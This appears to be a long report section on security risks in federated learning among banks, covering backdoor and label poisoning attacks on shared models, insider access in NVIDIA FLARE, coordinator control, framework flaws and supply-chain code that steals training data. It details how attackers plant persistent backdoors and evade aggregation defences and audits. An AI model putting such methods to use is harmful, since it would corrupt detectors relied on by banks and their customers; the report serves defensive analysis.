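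An input can be common in the world but rare at every member except one. *Badfu* (Lu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a paper about attacks through data-deletion requests, notes that a hospital may specialise in certain diseases and so hold a large share of the examples of one class. An attacker who compromises that hospital would gain significant influence over what the model learns about those diseases. The paper presents this as a plausible assumption about cross-silo networks and does not measure how often it holds.

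A bank with only 2% of the network's transactions might hold nearly all the examples of a fraud found in one region. It would have little weight in the average, but its labels would largely determine what the model learned about that fraud.

Replacing the average with a more cautious rule does not necessarily help. *Attack of the Tails* warns that filters for unusual updates can also remove the honest members whose examples would correct the error. *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* (2024) proves that when members' data differ enough, plain averaging is within a constant factor of the best any rule can do against false labels. The proof covers only members who poison their labels but otherwise train honestly.

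### One compromised surveillance agency

The closest test of one compromised organisation among a few comes from video surveillance. In *STAIN-FL*, Kaur, Mohan and colleagues (2026) simulated four agencies that jointly trained a model to tell videos of incidents from videos of normal activity. They used 1,900 real surveillance videos, half of them showing one of 13 kinds of incident. They gave the coordinator 380 for testing and divided the other 1,520 among the agencies by the kinds of incident each would normally meet, with some overlap. The compromised agency was the largest, with 582 videos, or 38% of those used for training.

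The attacker wanted the model to classify incidents filmed in dim light as normal. Starting in round 50, the compromised agency relabelled its own dim incidents as normal and trained on them along with the rest of its data. It also multiplied its updates by 1.5 and confined them to the parameters that had changed least, which the honest agencies were less likely to overwrite later. The attack therefore combined data poisoning with some model poisoning, and false labels alone might have achieved less.

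All four agencies took part in each of 1,000 rounds. During the attack phase, the compromised agency sent poisoned updates either continuously or intermittently. Kaur and colleagues tested both patterns with federated averaging and with FedProx, a variant that keeps each member's training closer to the shared model. In the table, attack success is the highest share of dim incidents that the model classified as normal. Each figure is an average over five versions of the attack, each run five times.

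| Attack pattern | Aggregation | Highest attack success | Drop in ordinary accuracy during the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occasional | Federated averaging | 56.7% | 1.66 points |
| Continuous | Federated averaging | 77.1% | 7.51 points |
| Occasional | FedProx | 54.2% | 1.03 points |
| Continuous | FedProx | 72.6% | 4.23 points |

Ordinary accuracy varied by two or three points from round to round even without an attack, so the coordinator probably would not have noticed the occasional version. The continuous version was more effective but also easier to notice, at least under federated averaging.

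After the attack stopped, the backdoor weakened quickly at first and then lingered. In the occasional version of the attack under federated averaging, its success rate on dim incidents was at least 50% in only two or three later rounds, but at least 25% in 336 rounds on average. By another measure in the same paper, the rate settled below 25% after about 120 rounds. Both figures can be right only if "settled" allows for later rises, so the rate probably hovered around 25%.

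Ordinary mistakes may account for part of that lingering quarter. Dim footage is hard to interpret, and the success rate counts every dim incident the model called normal, including those an unpoisoned model would also have missed. The peaks of over 50% are therefore better evidence of a backdoor than the lower rates that followed.

Kaur and colleagues tested the shared model only on the coordinator's videos and did not measure the effect at each agency. But all four agencies would receive that model, so the three honest ones would start to miss incidents in dim footage even though their own labels were correct. How many they missed would depend on how much of their footage was dim and on the kinds of incident they handled.

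### One error at ten banks

Sharing a model makes the banks' errors coincide. Suppose each of the ten banks trained its own model, and each model independently had a one in ten chance of missing a new type of fraud. On average, one bank would miss it, and the chance that all ten would miss it is one in ten billion. If the banks instead share one model with the same one in ten chance, the average is still one bank, but there is a one in ten chance that all ten miss the fraud, and otherwise none do.

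Separate models would not be fully independent, because banks see many of the same frauds and buy similar software, so the true difference is smaller. It still matters a great deal to a criminal, who has to start again at the next bank after getting past one of ten separate models. With a shared model, a payment that gets past it at one bank will probably get past it at the others.

The banks also lose the chance to notice the error by comparing results. If they used separate models and one bank let through a fraud that the other nine blocked, that bank would ask why, but with a shared model all ten let it through. They would learn of the error only from something outside the model, such as customers' complaints, which might take weeks to arrive.

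### An intruder that no organisation detects

Intrusion detection is a good example because a single attack often crosses several organisations' networks. *ENTENTE* (Xu, Li and colleagues, February 2026) describes a federated detector for independent organisations, or branches of one organisation, that may not pool their network logs. The shared model treats machines as points and their communications as connections between them. It learns which connections are normal and flags unlikely ones, which can reveal an intruder moving from one compromised machine to others.

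If the model has learned to classify one kind of malicious connection as normal, the intruder can use that kind of connection anywhere in the network without setting off an alarm. In one test, Xu and colleagues divided logs from Los Alamos National Laboratory among four simulated members. The compromised member's logs contained 495 of the 517 malicious connections, and 492 of those crossed into another member's network. An attacker there would have a clear reason to corrupt the shared model, because the other members might otherwise detect the intrusion.

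The compromised member added malicious connections to its own training logs to make them look routine, and multiplied its updates. Xu and colleagues then measured what share of the malicious connections escaped detection.

| Logs | With a limit on the size of updates | Without the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos, four members | 9.3% | 11.4% in a mild attack, 40.6% in a stronger one |
| OpTC, three members | 13.4% to 17.7% | 28.2% in a mild attack |

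Without the limit, the strongest attacks made the numbers in the model grow until training failed, which every member would notice. With the limit, 9.3% of the malicious connections in the Los Alamos logs went undetected in each of the five attacks, from the weakest to the strongest. Xu and colleagues do not report how many went undetected without an attack, but the constant rate suggests that the detector would have missed most of these connections anyway.

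The limit clearly helped against this attack, which relied on scaled updates. It is less clear what the test shows about real use, because the detector performed poorly on the Los Alamos logs even without poisoning. Its average precision, which summarises how many alarms are genuine at different settings, was then below 1%. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that these results are far from ideal. The detector worked much better on the OpTC logs.

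An older study, *CERBERUS* (Naseri, Shen and colleagues, 2022), shows the effect of poisoning in a much larger group. It used 35 million security events from 5,419 organisations to train a federated model that predicts the next event on a machine, which could help a security team prepare for an attacker's next step. The model chose among 1,465 types of event with a precision of 0.69, compared with 0.84 for a model trained on all the data in one place.

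Naseri and colleagues then used 37 compromised organisations, which they put at 1% of those in a round, to teach the model to predict a chosen event whenever a certain common event had occurred. The model made this false prediction with an accuracy of 0.94, while its precision on the normal task fell only from 0.69 to 0.65. When the attackers were active only in the last ten of the 200 rounds, the accuracy of the false prediction was 0.78 and precision on the normal task stayed at 0.69. A security team that relied on the model could prepare for the wrong event while the model's other predictions remained as good as before.

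Defences reduced the attack's accuracy but also made the model less useful. Limiting the size of updates lowered the attack's accuracy to 0.57 and left the model with a precision of 0.60 on its normal task. With the trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest values of each parameter before averaging, the attack's accuracy was 0.68, or 0.83 in an artificial version where each organisation had only one type of event. Naseri and colleagues suggest that the trimmed mean works by removing updates that differ from the rest, which fails when all the honest updates differ too.

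### Why average accuracy looks normal

Most of these attacks barely changed the overall score, because it averages over many inputs and the attacks affected only a few. When Tolpegin and colleagues made 40% of the members malicious, the model stopped recognising dogs entirely, but its accuracy over all ten classes fell only from 78.3% to 74.4%. The model had previously recognised about 69% of dogs, so this loss alone should have lowered overall accuracy by nearly seven points. Gains in the other classes must have offset about three of those points, perhaps because a model that labels more animals as cats also recognises more cats.

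Errors on rare classes are even easier to hide. If one payment in 200 is fraudulent and one type of fraud makes up a tenth of all cases, that type accounts for one payment in 2,000. A model that misses every case of it loses at most 0.05 percentage points of accuracy.

Measures designed for rare events can also fail to reveal an attack's damage. For the Los Alamos logs, Xu and colleagues report the chance that the detector ranks a random malicious connection as more suspicious than a random normal one. Without the limit on updates, this chance fell only from 97.3% in the mild attack to 96.2% in the stronger one, while the share of malicious connections that escaped detection rose from 11% to 41%. The ranking hardly changed, but many malicious connections now scored just below the alarm threshold.

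A weak attack can be hard to see for a mathematical reason. *Targeted Label-Flipping and Oversampling Attacks on Federated Conditional GANs* (Shah and Ghosh, 2026) studies models that generate synthetic examples of a requested class. It proves that the damage to the attacked class grows in proportion to the strength of the poisoning, while the model's deviation from the true data grows with the square of the strength. Halving the strength therefore halves the damage but cuts the deviation to a quarter. The result is about generative models, so it may not carry over exactly to a fraud detector.

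Reassuring results based on average accuracy need careful interpretation for the same reason. In *Enabling Privacy-Preserving Cyber Threat Detection with Federated Learning*, Bi, Li and colleagues (2024) trained models to detect spam text messages and malicious Android apps. When up to 5% of the members poisoned their data, accuracy fell by no more than 0.14%. This is good evidence that a few members cannot easily ruin such a model with bad data. But the simulated attackers were trying to make the model worse in general. A member who wanted to keep one family of malicious apps from being detected might have succeeded without changing that figure much.

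Reporting results separately for each class would have exposed the missing dogs immediately. To do this for a rare type of fraud, however, the coordinator needs correctly labelled test cases, and the only bank with examples of that fraud may be the one that mislabelled them. A backdoor can also go unnoticed even in a common class, since results for incidents as a whole would not show that the model misses the dim ones.

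### Whether a bank can train the error away

Many organisations would train the shared model further on their own data before using it (fine-tuning), which could remove the error at some banks. If a bank has plenty of correctly labelled cases of the hidden fraud, fine-tuning will raise the fraud probability the model assigns to them, with no false labels from other members to counteract it. If the bank has no such cases, its data will not directly correct the error.

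Fine-tuning is therefore least useful to the banks that depend most on the shared model. They joined the network to learn about the fraud, whereas the banks that could repair the error already knew about it from their own records.

None of the experiments above tested fine-tuning at a single member, but some show what happens when the whole network keeps training after an attack. Tolpegin and colleagues found that a model could still become accurate if the poisoning stopped early. Their members all had similar data, so every honest one could help correct the model. In *STAIN-FL*, hundreds of rounds of further training removed most of the backdoor's peak effect but left some of it, or at least errors that look the same. A single agency fine-tuning alone would have fewer correct examples than the four together, but averaging would not dilute its corrections.

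Whether fine-tuning removes the backdoor also depends on which parameters the attacker changed. The compromised agency in *STAIN-FL* changed only parameters that had moved little in earlier training. Fine-tuning on similar data might also move them little, leaving the backdoor in place. A bank could train harder to shift them, but doing so on its own records could make the model worse at detecting frauds that only other banks had seen.

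A bank can also keep a model trained only on its own data and compare its results with the shared model's. Its own model may even be more precise, as Naseri and colleagues found for a few organisations. If the bank's model flags a payment that the shared model passes, someone can investigate. This works only for kinds of fraud the bank has seen before, because its own model is no more likely than the poisoned one to flag other kinds.

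## What insiders at a member or at the coordinator can do

Poisoning a shared fraud model requires access to a bank's records, its training program, its machines or the central server. Several people need that access for their ordinary work. The table lists six jobs that most networks have in some form, though one person may do several of them.

| Job | Ordinary access | What an insider could change | Who could notice | Direct reach |
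|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data labeller | The records the bank assigns to them | The labels on those records | A second labeller who checks the same records | One bank's data |
| Data engineer | The pipeline that turns bank records into training data | Any record or label, and the reported number of records | Colleagues who compare the training data with the originals | One bank's data and weight |
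| Model lead | The training program and its settings | The update at every bank that runs the lead's code | Administrators who read the code first | One bank, or all ten |
| Site administrator | The machine on which a bank trains | The bank's update, its access rules and its log | The bank's own security staff | One bank |
| Network administrator | The connections between a bank and the server | Whether and when updates arrive | The coordinator, when a bank drops out | One bank, or all ten if employed by the coordinator |
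| Coordinator's operator | The central server | The aggregation, the model sent out and the server's log | Members who compare or test what they receive | All ten banks |

Corrupting one bank's update also affects the other nine banks, but only after the coordinator averages it with theirs. The last column excludes this indirect effect.

### Labels and data pipelines

A labeller's influence depends mainly on how the bank divides the work. Suppose 600 of the 1,000 near-identical fraud cases in the earlier example are at one bank. If ten labellers there share the cases equally and one marks all 60 of hers "legitimate", the model learns a fraud probability of 94%. If one specialist handles all 600 and mislabels them, the probability falls to 40%, as before, and the fraud can get through. The bank could catch this by having a second labeller check a sample of the specialist's cases, but the coordinator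 could not because it never sees the labels.

A data engineer can change all 600 labels no matter how many people assigned them, because the pipeline handles the records after labelling. If the same pipeline prepares the bank's test data, the tests will contain the same false labels and the model will appear to pass. The engineer also controls the record count the bank reports, which sets the bank's weight in federated averaging.

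### The four roles in NVIDIA FLARE

NVIDIA FLARE, the open-source software that Roth and colleagues used for their simulated banks, divides power among four roles, which NVIDIA's *Terminologies and Roles* defines. Each project has one Project Admin, who enrols the participants and manages the central server. An Org Admin manages one organisation's machines. A Lead Researcher runs the training, and a Member Researcher helps prepare a site for it.

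Labellers and data engineers need no FLARE role. NVIDIA leaves data storage, cleaning and access to each site's IT department, so FLARE's access controls don't restrain the people who prepare the training data.

For the people who do have roles, each organisation writes its own rules about what they may do at its site. NVIDIA's *Identity Security* gives a sample set:

| Right at the site | Project Admin | Org Admin | Lead | Member Researcher |
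|---|---|---|---|---|
| Submit a training job | Yes | No | Yes | Only from the site's own organisation, one other named organisation, or one named person |
| Include custom code in a job | Yes | No | Only at their own organisation | No |
| Restart or shut down the software | Yes | Only at their own organisation | Only at their own organisation | No |
| Look into files from a distance | Yes | Only at their own organisation | Only at their own organisation, and only to list and search them | No |

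What someone in a given role can do depends on each bank's rules, not on the role's name. The same NVIDIA page describes Member Researchers as observers who cannot submit jobs, but its sample rules let some of them do so. A bank that copied the sample would also let the Project Admin, who probably works for another organisation, run custom code on its machine. Each bank can set stricter rules, and NVIDIA states that the central server cannot override them.

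*A Pragmatic Framework for Federated Learning Risk and Governance in Academic Medical Centers* (McWeeney, 2026) describes a conflict over custom code between the Lead and the Org Admins at hospitals attached to universities. The Lead wants to send new training code to every site, but the Org Admins may see it as a threat to their systems and patients' data. If they refuse it, the Lead has to ask each of them to make every change by hand. Someone who had compromised a site could then alter the code there to extract data or damage the model. If the ten banks accepted custom code, one Lead would control the training at all of them, whereas if they refused it, each bank's administrator would control the training at that bank.

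A Lead can also do harm without custom code by choosing the wrong model. McWeeney gives the example of a malicious or careless Lead who picks a large language model that memorises its training data, so that someone can later recover patients' records by prompting it. With genetic data there may also be legal consequences, because US rules restrict bulk access by people who live in certain "countries of concern" or work for organisations there, even though the data never leave the hospital.

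An Org Admin has an approved way to change the updates their site sends. FLARE can pass everything a site sends through a privacy filter, which might add random noise to hide details of individual records. According to NVIDIA's *Site Policy Management*, the Org Admin can install filters that the site designed. The other banks would expect some distortion in that site's updates, so they would have trouble telling a filter that only protects customers from one that also pushes the model in a chosen direction. The Org Admin also writes the site's access rules, so the limits in the sample do little to restrain an Org Admin at their own bank.

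Dividing rights among roles works only if different people hold them. FLARE can give someone a different role in each study, so an Org Admin in one can be the Lead in another. A small bank might have only one person with the skills for both jobs. That person could write the training code, approve it and run it without a colleague looking at it.

Network administrators have no FLARE role either. With the usual settings, encryption prevents a network administrator who lacks the keys from reading or changing a bank's updates, but not from delaying or blocking them. Blocking updates can help an accomplice at a malicious bank. If a network administrator at the coordinator cut off four honest banks, the malicious bank's share of an equal-weight average would rise from a tenth to a sixth. The coordinator would see immediately that four banks were missing, but it might mistake this for a fault.

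### Why the coordinator's operator is the most powerful

A malicious bank has to outweigh the other nine, but the server's operator can ignore all ten updates and write any numbers into the model. NVIDIA's *Security FAQ* explains that in federated averaging, the server aggregates the updates and holds the final model. Any filter for suspicious updates would normally run on the server too, so the operator could switch it off or exempt one bank from it.

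The banks would have trouble detecting this, because none of them sees the others' updates and a backdoor could pass their tests. The operator could also send a backdoored model to one bank and a clean one to the rest. The banks could detect different versions by comparing short fingerprints of the files they received, but this would not help if all ten received the same backdoored model.

FLARE's log offers some protection. NVIDIA's *Auditing* describes a text file that records users' commands and the main events of each job, with reference numbers that link an event on the server to the matching one at a site. If the operator deleted the server's record of a job, the banks would still have theirs. But a change the operator made to the model on the server might leave no trace at any bank. And because the log is an ordinary text file, anyone with full control of the machine could probably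 edit it.

Nobody at the coordinator can rewrite a bank's own access rules, but every bank receives the shared model from one server, so a compromise of that server could affect them all. NVIDIA's argument that local control over security prevents any single point of compromise from affecting the whole system therefore holds only for the access rules.

Even a bank's access rules depend partly on the Project Admin, who controls the root certificate used to verify all the others. The bank's software uses the name, organisation and role in each user's certificate to decide what that user may do. A dishonest Project Admin could issue a certificate that describes a stranger as the bank's own Lead, and the software would give the stranger the Lead's rights. A bank can reduce this risk by adding its own login system, which FLARE allows.

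In FLARE's original set-up, the Project Admin also generates every participant's private key, the secret that proves its identity. Anyone who kept copies of the keys could impersonate any bank. NVIDIA's *Distributed Provisioning* describes an alternative in which each participant creates its own key and never shares it. The Project Admin then has no keys to copy, but still signs the certificates and so could enrol an invented participant.

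The operator may also be able to work out members' data from their updates. McWeeney warns that someone with access to the server's model and successive updates can reconstruct or infer a member's training data. For example, suppose a simple model multiplies the amount of a payment by one parameter and adds a constant, and a bank takes one training step on a single payment. The constant changes in proportion to the model's error, and the parameter changes in proportion to the error times the amount. If the constant falls by 0.002 and the parameter by 0.5, dividing 0.5 by 0.002 gives the amount, 250. Real updates combine many payments and many steps, which makes exact recovery much harder. Homomorphic encryption lets the server add up updates without being able to read them. In NVIDIA's benchmarks, it made training take 20% longer and messages 15 times larger. McWeeney adds that some attacks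 still extract information when a network uses both encryption and random noise, but that they require inside knowledge of the system.

FLARE's encryption needs the original set-up, because all participants must have matching configurations. If the Project Admin runs the server and also prepares the decryption keys, the banks have to trust that person not to keep a copy. They could avoid this by having different people prepare the keys and run the server.

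A network can also run without a permanent central operator. In swarm learning, which FLARE supports, the software picks a participating site at random to aggregate each round. In a network of ten banks, no single operator would control the whole run, but an insider at any one bank would have a 99.5% chance of at least one turn as aggregator in 50 rounds.

### Malicious, careless and impersonated insiders

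Malicious insiders know which checks their colleagues run, so they can choose changes that pass them and a time when nobody is looking.

Careless employees have no target. Their mistakes are more likely to make the model worse in general than to create a backdoor, and a drop in accuracy is easier to spot. The greater danger is that they let someone else in. FLARE's documentation points to several ways this could happen:

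- A Project Admin might send a participant's startup kit in the same message as its password. NVIDIA advises using separate channels.
- With the newer set-up, a site can skip the step that checks whether its root certificate is genuine.
- A site can add its own check on who may run what. If the check gives no answer, FLARE treats this as approval, so a programming mistake could let every request through.

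An employee whose credentials are stolen may have done nothing wrong and may not know about the theft. A thief with a Lead's kit and password gets the Lead's rights, and the log records the thief's actions under the Lead's name. FLARE's certificates are valid for up to 360 days, so a stolen one could work for most of a year if nobody notices. The damage depends on which credentials are stolen. A labeller's login gives access to some labels at one bank, but the key behind the root certificate would let a thief create new identities throughout the network. NVIDIA acknowledges that identity security "depends on the trust of the involved people", since people have to hand out the kits.

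McWeeney considers a malicious individual at a medical centre unlikely and is more concerned about partner organisations. The paper gives no figures for either risk, and two of McWeeney's co-authors work for NVIDIA, but a dishonest partner does pose a different problem from a malicious individual. If a bank's managers decide to cheat, its labellers, engineers and administrators are all following instructions, so vetting them or limiting their access does not help. The bank also has no reason to report what it finds in its own logs.

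### A member that cheats as a matter of policy

*FedThief* (Zhang and Ye, 2025) describes an attack in which cheating members damage the shared model and keep a better one for themselves. A bank might use such an attack to leave its competitors with a worse model than its own. Ordinary sabotage would not give it this advantage, because the bank would receive the same damaged model as everyone else.

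Each cheating member trains three models. The first follows the shared model and produces the harmful updates, the second is private and learns from the member's own records, and the third estimates the damage that the harmful updates cause. The member combines their predictions, giving more weight to the models that do better on examples it has set aside, and uses the result to train the private model further. This lets the member learn from the honest members' work while correcting for some of the damage it has done.

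Zhang and Ye simulated 50 members with equal amounts of similar data and had 20% or 40% of the members cheat together. The results below are for the CIFAR-10 photographs with plain averaging. LIE and Min-Sum are existing methods for making harmful updates that resemble honest ones.

| Attack | Members who cheated | Accuracy of the shared model | Accuracy of the cheats' own model |
|---|---|---|---|
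| None | 0% | 61.3% | – |
| LIE | 20% | 50.8% | 53.1% |
| LIE | 40% | 41.4% | 52.2% |
| Min-Sum | 20% | 54.9% | 57.6% |
| Min-Sum | 40% | 38.8% | 56.0% |

The cheating members always ended up with a more accurate model than the honest members, but it was four to nine percentage points less accurate than the shared model would have been without an attack. Cheating therefore makes sense only for a member that values its lead over the others more than its own accuracy. The incentive may be weak for a bank, because it loses money on every fraud it misses, however many its competitors miss. It would be stronger if criminals moved to the banks with the worst detection.

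The experiment provides little evidence about what a single dishonest bank could do, because it used 10 or 20 cheats who shared the results of their private training. In the Min-Sum test with 40% cheating, the private model alone reached 50.2%, so most of the 56.0% came from the cheats' pooled work and the rest from the other two models. One dishonest bank in a network of ten would have only its own data, and Zhang and Ye acknowledge that scarce or unrepresentative data would reduce the benefit. With 20% cheating, the advantage was small throughout, and on the easier task of recognising handwritten digits it sometimes disappeared.

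Honest members might not realise that anything was wrong. In a real network, they would not notice a fall from 61% to 41% because they would never have seen the model that honest training would have produced. Comparing the network's model with ones they had trained separately could still warn them. In Zhang and Ye's tests, honest members often did worse in the poisoned network than they would have done alone, which would give them a good reason to leave even if they never identified the cheats.

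### Insiders hired under false names

US court cases show what insiders have done with ordinary IT jobs, though none of these cases involved federated learning. The largest recent group of cases involves North Koreans who used stolen identities to get remote work.

In April 2026, the Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme* reported that one such scheme had placed workers at more than 100 US companies, many in the Fortune 500. The organisers used the identities of more than 80 Americans between about 2021 and October 2024. The employers sent laptops to homes in the United States, where accomplices connected equipment that let the workers control the laptops from abroad. One person involved in the scheme gained access to files, including export-controlled technical data, at a California defence contractor that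 develops AI-powered equipment.

Most of these workers seem to have wanted salaries or data, but some allegedly changed their employers' systems. According to an indictment the Justice Department announced in June 2025, an Atlanta blockchain company hired a North Korean who was using a stolen identity in about December 2020. In March 2022 he changed the source code of two of the company's smart contracts, programs that move virtual currency automatically, and took about $740,000. Of these cases, this is the closest to model poisoning, because a trusted employee altered software the company relied on, more than a year after he was hired. A second defendant worked for a company in Serbia and recommended a new hire who was also a North Korean using a false name. An insider can therefore bring in others, so two labellers who are supposed to check each other's work may not be independent.

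In October 2026 the Justice Department (2026) announced further actions over schemes that had affected more than 70 US companies. Prosecutors charged 14 people (Otto, 2026, *DOJ charges 14 over a sprawling North Korean remote work scheme*). The employers included healthcare and cybersecurity organisations (Greig, 2026, *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms responsible for $3 million*). Investigators also searched more than 40 homes in Texas and seized 187 laptops and other devices.

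These figures show that people using false identities passed the hiring checks of large companies many times. Data engineers and model leads can often work remotely too, so a bank could also hire such a worker for a federated project. The figures count only the victims that investigators found, so they do not show what share of companies has hired such a worker, and they are not evidence that anyone wanted to corrupt a shared model.

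Some of the workers came through a supplier. In May 2026 the Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Schemes* described a New York man who used his company to supply "certified" IT workers, knowing that they were abroad and using false identities. He and his accomplices obtained work at more than 64 US companies. A client that carefully checked its own employees could still have let in one of these workers by trusting their supplier.

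## How compromised software, models and suppliers enter the network

Besides staff, suppliers provide software and hardware to the banks in a federated network. A bank also often starts from a model it did not train, and it may train on data it bought. Someone who tampers with any of these before delivery gets into every bank that uses it, without needing a job or a login at any of them.

| Part | Usual supplier | What a compromise could reach | How many of the ten banks share it |
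|---|---|---|---|
| Federated framework | A technology company or an open-source project | Training and credentials at each bank, and aggregation on the server | All ten, and the coordinator |
| Libraries the framework needs | Many separate open-source projects | Potentially everything the framework can reach | All ten, if they install the same release |
| Training code | The coordinator or the bank that leads the project | The records each bank trains on and the update it sends | All ten |
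| Pretrained starting model | An outside publisher, usually through the coordinator | The model's behaviour before the first round | All ten |
| Bought data | A data vendor | Some of the examples and labels | Those that buy it |
| Hardware, firmware and drivers | Chip and server makers, or a cloud provider | Anything in the machine's memory, including the model | Few or all, depending on whether they use the same cloud |

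### Flaws in the framework

A framework is the software that connects members to the server, checks their identities, and carries and combines their updates. NVIDIA FLARE is one, and Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues also review FATE, FedML, FedScale and Flower. Members of a network normally run the same framework, so they share its flaws.

NVIDIA announced three flaws in FLARE in its *Security Bulletin* (2026) of 28 April and released version 2.7.2 to fix them. The table also includes two critical flaws from 2022, listed in NVIDIA's *CVE-2022-31604* (2022) and in *CVE-2022-34668* (2022) from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute. CVE numbers identify flaws in a public catalogue, and severity scores range from 0 to 10.

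| Flaw | Severity | Account the attacker needs | What the attacker might do | Version with the fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2022-31604 | 9.8 | None | Run code, read or change data, stop the system | 2.1.2 |
| CVE-2022-34668 | 9.8 | None | Run code, read or change data, stop the system | 2.1.4 |
| CVE-2026-24178 | 9.8 | None | Gain extra rights, run code, read or change data, stop the system | 2.7.2 |
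| CVE-2026-24186 | 8.8 | Low-level | Run code | 2.7.2 |
| CVE-2026-24204 | 6.5 | Low-level | Read information | 2.7.2 |

NVIDIA's *CVE-2026-24178* (2026) describes a fault in how the FLARE Dashboard manages users, which could let an attacker without a login bypass its access checks. In a simulation by Roth and colleagues, banks got their credentials and training code through such a dashboard. An attacker who took over the dashboard might be able to enrol a fake bank or send tampered code to all the real ones.

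The second flaw from 2026 is in FOBS, the format FLARE uses to pack data sent between machines. According to NVIDIA's *CVE-2026-24186* (2026), a malicious FOBS message might make the receiving machine run the attacker's code. This flaw scores 8.8 instead of 9.8 only because the attacker needs a low-level account.

That requirement gives less protection in a federated network than in most companies' software, where it keeps outsiders away. To each bank, the other nine are outsiders, but they all need accounts to take part. If an ordinary member account is enough to exploit the flaw, any of the ten banks could do so, as could a thief with one bank's credentials. If the server also opens such messages, the attacker would be able to change the shared model directly instead of only contributing one update in ten. NVIDIA's description does not specify whether either condition holds, but both are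 plausible in a system whose members send the server messages in every round.

The third flaw also requires only a low-level account. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-24204* (2026) lists its effect as information disclosure. An attacker could not poison a model with this flaw alone, but might find a password or key that would help.

In three of the five flaws in the table, a machine opens a message from an untrusted sender without checking that it is safe. Both flaws from 2022 involved pickle, Python's built-in format for packing data, which can carry instructions that the recipient's machine runs when it opens the message. In CVE-2022-31604, FLARE used pickle to transport the credentials behind the network's certificates. The advisory for CVE-2022-34668, which Ecosyste.ms reproduces, pointed users to FOBS as the replacement, and four years later NVIDIA reported the same type of flaw in FOBS. This mistake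 is probably easy to repeat in federated learning because members have to exchange complicated data with parties they do not fully trust.

There is little evidence that anyone has exploited these flaws. CISA recorded no exploitation of the two more serious 2026 flaws when it assessed them on 29 April, but that was only a day after NVIDIA announced them. Exploit Intel's *CVE-2026-24204* (2026) shows the same assessment for the third. CISA also judged that attackers could automate an attack on the Dashboard.

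For CVE-2022-34668, Snyk's *Deserialization of Untrusted Data Affecting nvflare package* (2022) rates the available attack code as "mature" but mentions no actual attacks. Snyk also gives a 0.31% probability that someone will exploit the flaw within a month. Such estimates draw largely on attacks that security companies see across the internet, so they are a poor guide to the risk of a targeted attack on ten banks.

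A framework can have many published flaws because outsiders examine it closely and its developer reports what they find, so these advisories do not show that FLARE is less secure than its competitors. According to Safety's *PyPi*, for example, Oliver Sellwood reported a further flaw in March 2022 that could have let an unauthorised attacker make the system unavailable. He and Elias Hohl also found CVE-2022-34668.

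### Libraries that nobody at the bank chose

A framework relies on libraries from many other developers, and those libraries rely on others. In 2024, FLARE's developers had to upgrade Werkzeug, a library for web applications, because the old version had a flaw, according to Safety's *PyPi* (2024). A bank that installed FLARE would have installed Werkzeug with it, perhaps without anyone there having heard of it.

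Attackers can also tamper with a library. In November 2026, *Microsoft Agent Framework Releases Poisoned With Credential Stealer* (Kovacs, 2026) reported two malicious releases of a Microsoft package for building AI agents. Both were on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python programmers install software. Once installed, they stole credentials for Microsoft's Azure cloud and for two services that developers use to build and publish software. They did this when Python started, even if the victim never used the package.

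This was not an attack on federated learning, but it could easily lead to one. FLARE is also a Python package. If a bank trained in Azure on a machine that had one of the malicious releases, the thief might get into the bank's cloud account and change its data or model updates. Stealing a framework developer's publishing credentials could be worse, because the thief might be able to release a tampered version to every network that uses the framework.

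The XZ Utils case shows how patient such an attacker can be. In March 2024 Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, noticed that logins to a test machine were taking about half a second longer than usual. He traced the delay to XZ Utils, compression tools that most versions of Linux include. Someone using the name Jia Tan had contributed useful work to the project for about two years, gained the right to publish its releases, and then hidden code in it that would have given them control of affected machines over the internet. Freund discovered the code about five weeks after the first tampered release, before most stable versions of Linux included the tampered release.

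Jia Tan was in effect an insider at a supplier. The XZ Utils project gave its software away and had no contract with the organisations that relied on it, so they had no practical way to vet its volunteers. A bank's machines might have run XZ Utils for reasons unrelated to federated learning, but the hidden code could still have given its author control over the training.

### Training code from another party

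In many projects, the coordinator or the leading bank writes the training program and sends it to the others, an arrangement developers call "bring your own code". This gives the program direct access to each bank's records and to the update before it leaves the bank. An attacker could get the same access by breaking into an honest sender's computer.

Most research on malicious training code is about data theft. *Hidden Data Privacy Breaches in Federated Learning* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) simulated a network of 20 members whose server added a few lines to the training code. Each member's software still trained the shared model as usual, but it also made the model memorise some of that member's images. The server then recovered the images from the member's update.

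With small photographs, the server recovered all 512 images it targeted, while the best earlier attack recovered about 436. The copies were almost perfect when the server took 64 images, but at 512 they were poorer, though still recognisable, with an average similarity of 0.785 (1 means identical). The researchers tried five methods for detecting data theft, and none caught the attack. They report that the attack also works on networks with secure aggregation.

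*Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studies the theft of short, random-looking text such as account numbers, which a bank would worry about more than photographs. It considers an organisation that downloads a language model and trains it further, offline, on private records. The attacker supplies only the code that defines the model's structure and can later query the finished model, as any customer could.

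The researchers planted secrets such as passwords and phone numbers in the training data. Across three tasks, the attacker recovered 98% to 100% of them verbatim, while the model's scores on its normal work fell by less than 3%. An earlier attack that tampered with the model's parameters instead of its code recovered none. When secrets made up 0.68% of the text instead of 0.37%, the success rate dropped to 67% for the main model and 85% for a larger one.

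Four automated scanners raised no alert about the malicious code, and two AI models failed to identify the theft in a total of 30 audits. Adding random noise to the training stopped the attack completely but removed more than half of the improvement that the organisation wanted from the training. Li and colleagues point out that malicious code could switch the noise off.

*Don't Trust the AI Ecosystem* (Kim, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people would notice an attack called GradLock, which hides training images in a model's parameters. Anyone who knows where to look can then read the images out of the finished model. With its standard settings, GradLock had a negligible effect on accuracy. The images were damaged but still recognisable after the researchers compressed the model and trained it further.

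Kim and colleagues gave the malicious code to 30 final-year software students, who used it to train a face recognition model. Only five tried to inspect the code, and only one found the problem, with the help of an AI review tool. The paper's abstract instead gives a failure rate of 93.3%, which would mean two students found it. The students knew little about deep learning and had no reason to be suspicious, so a bank's security staff should do better. But the automated audits by Li and colleagues suggest that even careful checking may not be enough.

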